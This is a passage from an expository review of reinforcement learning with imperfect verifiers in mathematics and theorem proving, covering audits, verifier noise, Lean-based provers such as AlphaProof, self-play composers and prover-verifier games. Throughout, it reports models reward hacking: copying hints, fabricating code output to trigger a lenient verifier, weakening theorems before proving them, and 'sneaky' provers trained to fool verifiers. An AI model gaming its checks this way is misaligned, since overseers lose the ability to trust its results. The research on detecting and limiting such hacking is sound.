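| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier reward only | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
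| Unprojected correction, all audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

When trained on the verifier's reward alone, the model learned to copy the hint, and its average reward rose from 0.695 to 0.994. Adding audits reversed this. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses worked almost as well as auditing all of them, and took an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293.

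Projection only made the correction faster. After five rounds of full auditing, the projected correction had reached 85.0% correctness on a separate set of prompts and the unprojected one 65.6%, but the unprojected correction ended slightly higher. The task also suited audits, because it had one obvious shortcut that most audited errors would have exposed.

Random audits did less well in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026). Li, Wang and colleagues trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles and programming problems, with a weak check on every response and a stronger check on some of those that passed. They found that the penalty for a caught error matters. Suppose a group of eight responses contains two errors that the weak check accepted and six responses that it rejected. If the audit changes the errors' rewards from 1 to 0, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns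 nothing from the group. If it changes them to −1, each error's advantage goes from +1.73 to −1.73, and the model learns to avoid those errors.

Li and colleagues also found it best to audit the groups with the fewest accepted responses first, because an uncaught error has the largest advantage there. On the programming problems, this nearly eliminated accepted errors within about ten steps. Auditing accepted responses at random, with the same penalty, left errors at 46% to 56% of all responses late in training and used about twice as many audits. On the arithmetic puzzles, they tested two corrections that, like the one in Moya's experiment, give caught errors extra weight to stand in for unaudited ones. These reduced errors too, but accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with the targeted audits, so an unbiased correction can still be too noisy for efficient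 training.

### Why random errors are easier to tolerate

Other research found that models can learn well from noisy verifiers. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a verifier that makes mistakes at random. Let J be the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.6. The expected advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the model improves if J is positive and gets worse if J is negative. In this theory, as long as J is positive, noise slows training but does not change where it ends up. Rad and colleagues confirmed the reversal at J = 0 by randomly flipping rewards while training a model to write Python programs.

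Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where J was still 0.4. Random noise can also lower the final accuracy when the number of training steps is limited.

If a verifier's error rates are known, training can correct for them. Cai and colleagues consider a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. They replace each reward r, which is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, with (r − 0.1)/0.7, so an acceptance counts as 1.29 and a rejection as −0.14. On average, right answers then earn 1 and wrong answers 0. Another version needs only the rate of wrongful rejections, which they estimated by having a second model recheck some of the rejected answers. Training with this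 version raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 33.7%, compared with 31.6% for an uncorrected rule-based checker.

These results do not contradict the three limits, because the assumption that errors are random is information about correctness. If a verifier errs independently each time, a wrong answer that it accepts once will probably fail on another attempt. Moya and colleagues consider a verifier that accepts the same wrong answers every time. Suppose two verifiers each accept 30% of a model's wrong answers. If the first does so at random, every wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.3, and the model gains nothing by switching from one wrong answer to another. If the second always accepts a particular 30%, those answers get a reward of 1 every time. The model can learn to give only those answers, and the share of its wrong answers that the verifier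 accepts then rises from 30% to 100%.

In the language-model experiment, the verifier initially accepted every right answer and about 56% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.44. The model should have improved if the verifier's errors had been random, but its accuracy fell to 2.2%. By then the verifier was accepting 99% of wrong answers, and J was close to zero.

Cai and colleagues tested errors that were not purely random by making the verifier reject correct answers more often in some formats than in others. Training without correction lowered the model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with their two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. But the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, so the model could not get more of them accepted by changing the format. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions fail if particular phrases make a verifier more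 likely to accept an answer.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors on the same arithmetic task. Moderate random noise delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Systematically rejecting correct answers also only delayed learning, even when the verifier rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive text that fooled the language detector.

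Systematically accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage, and the extent depended on the behaviour this rewarded. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off below the normal result. When the word was "python", the model began writing code and making up the code's output, which caused the collapse described earlier. The initial error rate did not reliably predict the damage. A verifier that accepted answers close to the true value, whether too high or too low, caused a plateau. Accepting near misses on only one side let through fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, probably because it taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

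A systematic error can also be harmless if the model does not learn to exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) distinguishes natural flaws in test suites from those that researchers plant. Gupta and Joshi report that natural gaps in the tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. The probability of accepted errors did not grow over 800 training steps.

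## Why not train on the exact checker alone?

If every output is a formal proof, a developer can leave out the learned verifier and take the reward directly from Lean. An invalid proof then gets no reward, however convincing it looks, so training cannot reinforce errors that a learned verifier would miss, as it did in MiniMax's failed first attempt. Several groups have trained theorem provers this way, with strong results.

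### How AlphaProof learns from Lean

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, a theorem prover. Because few problems existed in Lean, the team fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about 1 million ordinary-language problems into it, producing many versions of each and about 80 million formal problems in total. On a test set of 50 olympiad problems, the model's first translation was correct 60% of the time. The team kept the faulty translations for training because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

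AlphaProof combines a neural network of 3 billion parameters with a search program. The network reads the current goals and hypotheses, proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The search tries these tactics in Lean and concentrates on the most promising branches. The network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. After that, reinforcement learning repeated this loop:

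1. A scheduler picks a problem and decides at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it. It favours new problems and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time.
2. The search runs until Lean accepts a proof or disproof, or until the computing budget runs out. Problems that AlphaProof has failed on before get a larger budget.
3. Successful proofs and disproofs go into the training data, and the system discards failed attempts.
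4. The network learns to predict the tactics in the successful attempts and the number of steps that remained.

A disproof here is a proof of the statement's negation. Each tactic has a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits a goal into two parts that need 3 and 7 more tactics, the total reward from that point is −7 rather than −10, because only the longer part counts. This encourages AlphaProof to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

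The network's estimate of the remaining steps is learned and can be wrong. A bad estimate wastes search time, but it cannot make an invalid proof earn a reward.

When ordinary search doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof trains again specifically for that problem. Gemini helps to generate hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof runs the same loop on the variants and the original. The table shows the share of problems solved on two test sets, one of 258 past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry, and one of 189 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. A TPU is a Google chip for AI computations.

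| Average computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes, search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours, search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after two to three days of extra training on each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and their combined score of 28 out of 42 was at silver-medal level. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two later systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam.

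### Rewards for individual proof steps

AlphaProof builds proofs one tactic at a time, but many other provers write a whole proof and get a single verdict on it. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, get more information from the same check. When a proof fails, Lean's error log shows which tactics caused errors. They use it to score each tactic:

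- 1 if the whole proof passes
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error
- −0.1 if the tactic contains the first error or comes after it

The last rule treats every step after an error as wrong, because the later steps build on an invalid one. Kim and Yun subtract the group's pass rate from each score and add the result to the usual group-relative advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token usually names the tactic and so determines what the step will do.

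Suppose two of eight proofs pass, so that the pass rate is 0.25. The advantages at the first token of a tactic are then:

| Tactic | From the whole proof | From the step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a proof that passes | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| Before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| At or after the first error | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

A sound step in a failed proof gets almost the same penalty as a broken one. If all eight proofs fail, the advantage from the whole proof is zero, but the step scores of −0.05 and −0.1 remain, so the group still provides a weak signal. Ordinary training would get no signal from it.

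Kim and Yun tested the method on STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters. They used MiniF2F, a set of 244 problems that range from school competitions to early undergraduate mathematics, and counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts passed. STP-Lean solved 56.7% before the extra training. Whole-proof rewards added 1.2 percentage points, and combining them with step rewards added 2.5, a difference of about three problems. Step rewards alone raised the score only to 56.8%. On ProofNet, which has 186 theorems from undergraduate textbooks, whole-proof rewards and the combination both ended at 19.0%, compared with 19.1% before training.

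The gain may be modest partly because a step-level check in Lean shows that a tactic is valid, but not that it brings the proof closer to completion. For example, if the goal is "p or q", the tactic `left` commits the proof to showing p. Lean accepts this step even if only q can be proved.

### GAR: a problem composer against a solver

A prover that trains on a fixed set of problems wastes effort on those it always solves and those it never solves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *GAR* (short for generative adversarial reinforcement learning), train a second model to write new problems. This composer is an attacker in the sense that it earns more when the solver fails more often, provided the solver succeeds at least once. Each round has four steps:

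1. The composer receives 1,024 pairs of ordinary-language problems from a collection of 793,243 and merges each pair into one harder problem.
2. A translation model turns the new problems into Lean statements, and Lean filters out those that do not compile.
3. The solver writes 16 proofs for each remaining problem, and Lean checks them.
4. Both models train on the results.

Let p be the share of the 16 proofs that pass, and let m be the share in which the solver tried to change the theorem it had to prove. The rewards are:

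composer's reward = (1 − p) × (1 − m) if p > 0, and 0 if p = 0

solver's reward for a valid proof = 1, or 0.5 if the proof changed the theorem

The solver trains only on problems with a pass rate above 0 and no higher than 0.5. If it never changes the theorem, the results for one problem are:

| Proofs that pass | Composer's reward | Does the solver train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 0 | No |
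| 1 of 16 | 0.94 | Yes |
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 12 of 16 | 0.25 | No |
| 16 of 16 | 0 | No |

The composer gets no reward for a problem if the solver proves it every time, because 1 − p is then zero. It also gets no reward if every attempt fails, a rule meant to remove the incentive to write false theorems. The composer's advantage compares each reward with those of the other problems in the batch, so a reward of zero normally gives a negative advantage. If the solver proved each problem in a batch either every time or never, all the rewards would be zero and the composer would learn nothing from that batch.

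The drop from 0.94 to 0 also makes very hard problems risky for the composer. Let x be the solver's chance of success on each attempt. If the solver never changes the theorem, the composer's expected reward is (1 − x) − (1 − x)¹⁶, which is highest when x is about 0.17, or about one success in six attempts. If x is only 1/16, all 16 attempts fail 36% of the time, and the composer's reward is then 0.

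The terms for changed theorems address a form of reward hacking. Some provers change the theorem to an easier one while reasoning and then prove that. Lean correctly accepts the proof, so only a comparison with the original theorem reveals the change. Wang and colleagues chose a partial penalty because they feared a ban would also suppress useful self-correction. When they removed the penalty, the share of problems with at least one such change rose from 43% to 74% over five measurements, compared with less than 40% throughout when the penalty was in place. They counted every changed theorem as a failure in the final tests.

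### Did the composer help?

Wang and colleagues trained the prover Goedel-Prover-V2-8B in several ways and gave each version 32 attempts per problem on MiniF2F.

| Training | Problems solved, out of 244 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 190 |
| Solver alone, on existing problems | 189 |
| Solver with an untrained composer | 190 |
| Composer that rewrites single problems | 184 |
| GAR | 196 |

Only the version with a trained composer that merges problems improved. A second prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, went from 172 to 181 solved problems on MiniF2F, from 42 to 48 of 186 on ProofNet, and from 22 to 24 of 660 on a collection of Putnam problems. The gains are small, but they come from only three to five rounds of training.

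The composed problems got harder over five rounds. The original Goedel solver's success rate on samples of them fell from 29.2% to 7.7%, while the GAR-trained solver's rate was still 21.8% in the last round.

### Which problems are worth solving?

A problem can be hard without teaching the solver anything useful. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found this in much longer training runs. A 7-billion-parameter solver had to prove as many of 3,323 Lean problems as it could. For each unsolved problem, a composer wrote a related but easier one. Lean checked every proof, and the composer's reward again depended on how often the solver succeeded.

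Late in the run, the composer drifted towards convoluted theorems. More than 80% had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the target problems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times as long as in the target problems. The solver had more solvable problems to train on than before, but they did not help it solve more of the targets.

Bailey and colleagues reduced the drift with a learned judge. A language model scored each composed problem for clarity and relevance to its target, and they multiplied the composer's reward by this score. The new problems then stayed close to the targets in length and form. A curve fitted to the results predicts that 67.1% of targets would eventually be solved with the judge and 65.5% without it. This gap is only slightly larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty in the fit, although the version with the judge was ahead throughout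 training.

The system used Lean to check whether the proofs were valid and a language model judge to estimate whether the problems were useful. A composer could eventually learn to exploit the judge as well. In this experiment, though, the judge's scores stayed high for 200 rounds, and quality did not collapse as it had without the judge.

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure usefulness without a learned judge. It compares how training on a new problem's proof would change the solver with how training on a reference proof would. The closer the directions of the two changes, the higher the composer's reward. In the Lean experiment, the reference was a proof of the theorem the composer was given as a starting point. The composer learned to copy that theorem, and at one point 96% of the problems eligible for a reward were near-copies. Lean accepted their proofs because they were valid. Multiplying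 the reward by a measure of novelty reduced copying to less than 0.5%. With this correction, the solver solved 2,031 of the same 3,323 targets, compared with 2,010 for a reward based on difficulty alone. Each method was run once.

Even a large and growing set of proved theorems may have little value. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026), a composer that moves at random between related theorems can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially if the theorems are well connected. Chen and Li added a separate measure of diversity because, in practice, composers tend to produce artificially complex theorems.

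### When no proof is found

Because GAR cannot distinguish false theorems from hard ones, the composer also loses its reward for true theorems that are slightly too hard for the solver. Bailey and colleagues faced the same uncertainty before training. They started with 5,000 machine-translated problems, used the language model GPT-5 mini to flag those that translation errors had made unprovable, and removed about a third of the problems on that basis. Any provable theorems among these were removed without Lean having refuted them.

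AlphaProof's search for disproofs settles some of these cases, but its success varies widely. Some problems at the 2024 IMO required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

### What exact rewards cost

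With Lean alone, a model can be rewarded only for formal output, and producing formal problems takes a lot of compute and expert time. Translating AlphaProof's training problems into Lean took about 100,000 TPU days, more than the 80,000 used for the main reinforcement learning. Human experts translated the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO, and one problem took more than a day. Lean's library lacked so much of the necessary geometry that many olympiad questions were impractical even to state. For research mathematics, *Turing Agent* (2026) notes that someone must also define new concepts in Lean and check that they match the source.

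The same requirement applies to programs, where the reward is only as reliable as the specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write verified Dafny programs. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models exploited weak specifications without solving the intended tasks. After Tan removed vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work, the pass rate on the new set of tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

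Rewards also become rare as problems get harder. If a solver has a one in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, 16 attempts will all fail 98.4% of the time. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on the target problems alone left 1,346 of the 3,323 unsolved after 4 million attempts. Their composer and judge helped the solver solve almost 10% of those 1,346 after 8 million attempts. AlphaProof's variants help in a similar way, because partial success on an easier problem can provide a training signal when the original provides none.

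Lean does not check reasoning in ordinary language. Kim and Yun avoided the issue by training models that write only Lean code, but many provers first write a plan in prose. Wang and colleagues print one such response from a solver trained with GAR. The theorem concerns primitive roots, numbers whose powers run through every non-zero remainder modulo a prime. The plan argues that changing a number's sign never changes its order, the smallest positive power that gives remainder 1. This is false, since modulo 5 the number 1 has order 1 and −1 has order 2. The response still counted as a success because its Lean proof passed. In training with a group-relative advantage, the false argument would receive the same positive signal as the valid proof. To penalise it, a developer would need a verifier that can check the plan.

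## How do schemes that set a prover against a verifier work?

A verifier that checks prose has to learn from faulty arguments, which a second model can supply. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model called the prover writes an argument for an answer, and a weaker model, the verifier, decides whether to accept it. The prover can earn reward by getting a wrong answer accepted, and the verifier trains on the faulty arguments it accepted. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea from interactive proofs in complexity theory, where a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that may give false answers.

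### The original game

The original game uses yes-or-no questions. In one experiment, each image is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares that contains one small plus sign, and the question is whether the plus is blue. The prover sees the whole image. The verifier can look at only part of it, so it needs the prover's message to know where to look. The two networks train to reduce different losses:

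- verifier's loss = −log(probability the verifier gives to the correct answer)
- prover's loss = −log(probability the verifier gives to "yes")

When the plus is blue, both losses fall if the verifier answers yes, so the prover does best by sending the true position. When the plus is red, the prover's loss falls only if the verifier wrongly answers yes. The verifier's loss is calculated from the correct answer, so every training image needs a label.

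The aim is a verifier that is sound and complete. Sound means that no prover should be able to make it answer "yes" when the correct answer is no, and complete means that some prover should be able to make it answer "yes" whenever that is correct. In the image task, the prover learned to send the position of the blue plus. If there was none, it sent the position of the most convincing patch, and the verifier checked that position and rejected the claim.

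### Why the verifier has to commit first

A player commits when it settles on a strategy, which for a neural network means fixing its weights. The player that commits second can choose the best reply to the other's strategy. Anil and colleagues compared eight possible orders in which the prover commits, the verifier commits and the players receive the question.

If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn exactly how often the correct answer is "yes" for each message, and the prover does best by sending messages that contain no information. If half the images have a blue plus, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 50% after an uninformative message, and the prover's loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the messages instead let the verifier give "yes" a probability of 90% on half the images and 10% on the other half, the prover's average loss rises to about 1.20, because its loss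 increases more at 10% than it falls at 90%.

Other orders of play fail too. A verifier that knows the question before it commits to a strategy can always give that question's answer, so it never learns to check anything. If both players commit at the same time, they can get stuck with the prover sending noise and the verifier ignoring it, because neither gains by changing alone.

These problems disappear if the verifier commits to a strategy before the question is chosen. The prover will then use any loophole in that strategy, which lowers the verifier's reward. Anil and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the stable outcomes of this game are exactly the sound and complete ones, if a sound and complete strategy exists.

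Finding the prover's best reply at every step would take too much computation, so the researchers updated the two networks in turn. They then tested the verifier by freezing it and either training the prover further against it or optimising individual messages directly. The verifier rejected every false claim from the further-trained prover and about 99% of those with directly optimised messages. A verifier trained alongside a cooperative prover rejected none. High accuracy during training would not have revealed this difference, because a verifier can also score well by recognising a pattern in the prover's output that happens to accompany wrong answers.

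Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that the theorem fails when provers and verifiers can use a wider range of strategies than it assumes, for instance when the prover can choose its messages at random. They restore the result with a game in which the players exchange several messages and the losses depend on the worst question instead of the average one.

The researchers also tested several such games on computer programs. For each problem, they took two human-written solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a small bug into one, checking that the altered program failed at least one test. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The best games improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with training it alone. But the lone verifier also became much more accurate when the researchers replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the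 true label during training, so part of its disadvantage had come from how training used the labels.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024) because they wanted solutions that people could check. When they trained a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems, it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

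The problems came from a public collection with known answers, which the team extended with 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT. They gave half the problems to the prover and half to the verifier, so the two never trained on the same one. Training then repeated this loop:

1. The current prover and those from earlier rounds write solutions to the verifier's problems. SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, compares each final answer with the known one and labels the solution right or wrong.
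2. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its training data contain equal numbers of each.
3. A fresh copy of the prover trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the prompt assigns it a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role at random. The helpful role calls for right solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for wrong ones.
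4. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

In the first round, the verifier's examples come only from the starting model, which makes mistakes without being told to. Only the data carries over from one round to the next. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

To calculate the prover's reward, the training program first subtracts the average verifier score of a batch of solutions from each score. A solution that ends up above zero earns its score if it fits the role and loses the same amount if it does not. Every other solution gets −1. For the same four solutions, the rewards in the two roles would be:

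| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Right | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Right | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The flat −1 makes an unconvincing solution worthless even if it fits the role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritised the role, with a fixed penalty for every solution that didn't fit it. This worked worse, probably because the two roles drifted into different styles. A verifier can then separate right from wrong by recognising which role wrote the solution, without learning any mathematics. Under the main reward, a very small model could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last. Under the alternative, the roles remained easy to distinguish throughout.

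The sneaky prover's errors became harder to spot. In an example problem from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky solution correctly makes Shawna 9 but then gives 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3, it multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in the second solution is correct, so a reader has to compare the solution with the wording of the problem to find the mistake.

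### What the training achieved and what it cost

To measure the verifiers' robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new attackers that played only the sneaky role or maximised the verifier's score. These attackers needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack on versions from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth remained open to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4. OpenAI describes training as ending when the sneaky prover can no longer convince the verifier, but failing to find a convincing wrong solution does not prove that none exists.

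A larger verifier was not always better. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they also suspected that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If so, this would be a serious problem for schemes in which one model plays both roles.

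In the human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements of whether a solution was correct, with 45 seconds for each. They were faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, even though it solved many more problems. People also seemed to miss more of the sneaky prover's later errors, but only 10 people took part in that pilot. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

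This clarity limited the prover's accuracy, which rose only about half as much as that of a model trained purely for right answers. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover ended at about 60% accuracy and the other model at about 80%.

Because SymPy's labels depend only on final answers, the verifier learns to score bad reasoning highly if it reaches the right number. The known answers still keep both models from settling on a wrong result, as long as those answers are correct.

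### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee avoid most of the tax by using separate models to solve a problem and to make the solution checkable. They train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong one in its sneaky role.

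The sneaky translator receives the true answer in its prompt. Otherwise, it would have to solve the problem itself to be sure of giving a wrong answer, and it could give the right one by accident. The true answers also provide the solver's reward and the verifier's labels, and they determine whether the faithful translator gains or loses reward when it makes the solver's answer convincing.

Kim and Lee analyze the ideal form of this game, in which the verifier commits first. They prove that an outcome is stable exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts every translation with a right answer and rejects every solution with a wrong one. The solver can still make mistakes in a stable outcome. In the earlier game, the prover also had to be right on every problem, which real models rarely are.

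In the test, the solver and translator were both Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust.

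Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, a much larger loss than Kirchner and colleagues found. Its prover could not work through a problem before writing the proof, and Kim and Lee say this may explain much of the gap. The translations generally became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

A translation counts as "faithful" here if its final answer matches the solver's, even if the translator replaces the solver's reasoning with a different argument. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, so a faithful translator presents a wrong answer on nearly all of those, and users depend on the verifier to reject it.

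### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier of written proofs

Olympiad proofs often have no final answer to compare with a reference, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier and a proof generator without an exact checker. The generator earns reward for proofs that the verifier scores highly. It has no sneaky role, so it acts as an adversary only unintentionally.

The team collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. The verifier must list any faults it finds and then give a score. Its first reward was:

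reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The reward has a loophole, because a verifier that correctly scores a proof 0 gets full reward even if the fault it describes does not exist.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, a model that reads the verifier's analysis and judges whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. They trained it on analyses that mathematicians had graded, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. On proofs set aside for testing, the meta-verifier's average mark for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

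The meta-verifier catches false alarms but not missed errors. It is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious ones. Only the comparison with the expert's score penalises a verifier for missing an error.

The generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own work. If the layout is correct, its reward is:

reward = 0.76 × verifier's score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − verifier's score|) × meta-verifier's mark

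With a meta-verifier's mark of 1, this gives:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator learns to admit failure because, as the last two rows show, it gets 0.24 for admitting that a proof is worthless and nothing for calling it perfect. But the formula measures honesty by agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw in a proof, the generator gets 1.00 if it misses the flaw too, and only 0.76 if it reports the flaw and scores itself 0.

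### How automatic labels replaced the experts

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and took mathematicians longer to find. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof *n* times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the model makes *m* meta-checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least *k* valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
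4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives the meta-checks, the proof gets a label of 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the experts entirely. It works well for flaws that the verifier sometimes notices. If each analysis has a 10% chance of spotting a flaw, and the chances are independent, 64 analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier never recognises a certain kind of flaw, more analyses do not help. The proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns from that label. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no figure.

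The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four problems and part of a fifth at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times and rewrote the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so these scores don't depend on the model's own verifier. Every proof that earned full marks had also passed all 64 of the model's checks. The verifier's shared blind spots therefore cannot have been very common on competition problems, although the results don't show how many faulty proofs the automatic process accepted during training.

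Other learned verifiers still miss many faults. In tests on more advanced mathematics, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected only 55.8% of invalid proofs for reasons that matched the experts' notes. Two other models accepted more than 95% of valid proofs but rejected less than a third of invalid ones. The models scored higher when only their verdicts were counted, because some rejected invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. These tests used single models rather than repeated checks like Shao's, but repeated checks would also miss faults that most models overlook.

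### Where the labels come from

The schemes differ most in who or what decides that an output is wrong. The table lists where each scheme's labels come from and which errors both models could learn to accept.

| Scheme | Source of the labels | Errors both models could share |
|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Known colour of the plus in each image | Misleading messages that never came up in training |
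| Kirchner and colleagues | Known final answers, compared by SymPy | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer; mistakes in the ChatGPT-generated answers |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | Human-written solutions and failing tests | Undetected bugs in the human-written solutions |
| Kim and Lee | Known final answers, compared by SymPy | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Shao and colleagues, early rounds | Mathematicians' scores | Faults that the mathematicians missed |
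| Shao and colleagues, last two rounds | Repeated analyses and meta-checks by the model | Any fault that the model consistently fails to recognise |

An exact check of the final answer is reliable and takes little compute, but it doesn't test the steps. Mathematicians can judge the steps, but they are slow and sometimes wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026) tries to combine the advantages of both by using Lean to label individual steps and training a natural-language verifier on those labels.

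### Can competition replace the labels?

One argument for these games is that true claims have an advantage over false ones. A false argument has a flaw somewhere, so if one model is rewarded for exploiting flaws and another for catching them, the verifier should end up accepting only true claims. If this competition were enough, developers could eventually drop the labels.

In Kirchner's game, the labels determine both what the verifier learns and which convincing solutions count as deceptions. The theorem behind the game requires only that each problem has at least one solution labelled right and one labelled wrong, so the proof holds even if the labels are false. In that case, the stable outcome is a prover that argues for wrong answers labelled right and a verifier that accepts them.

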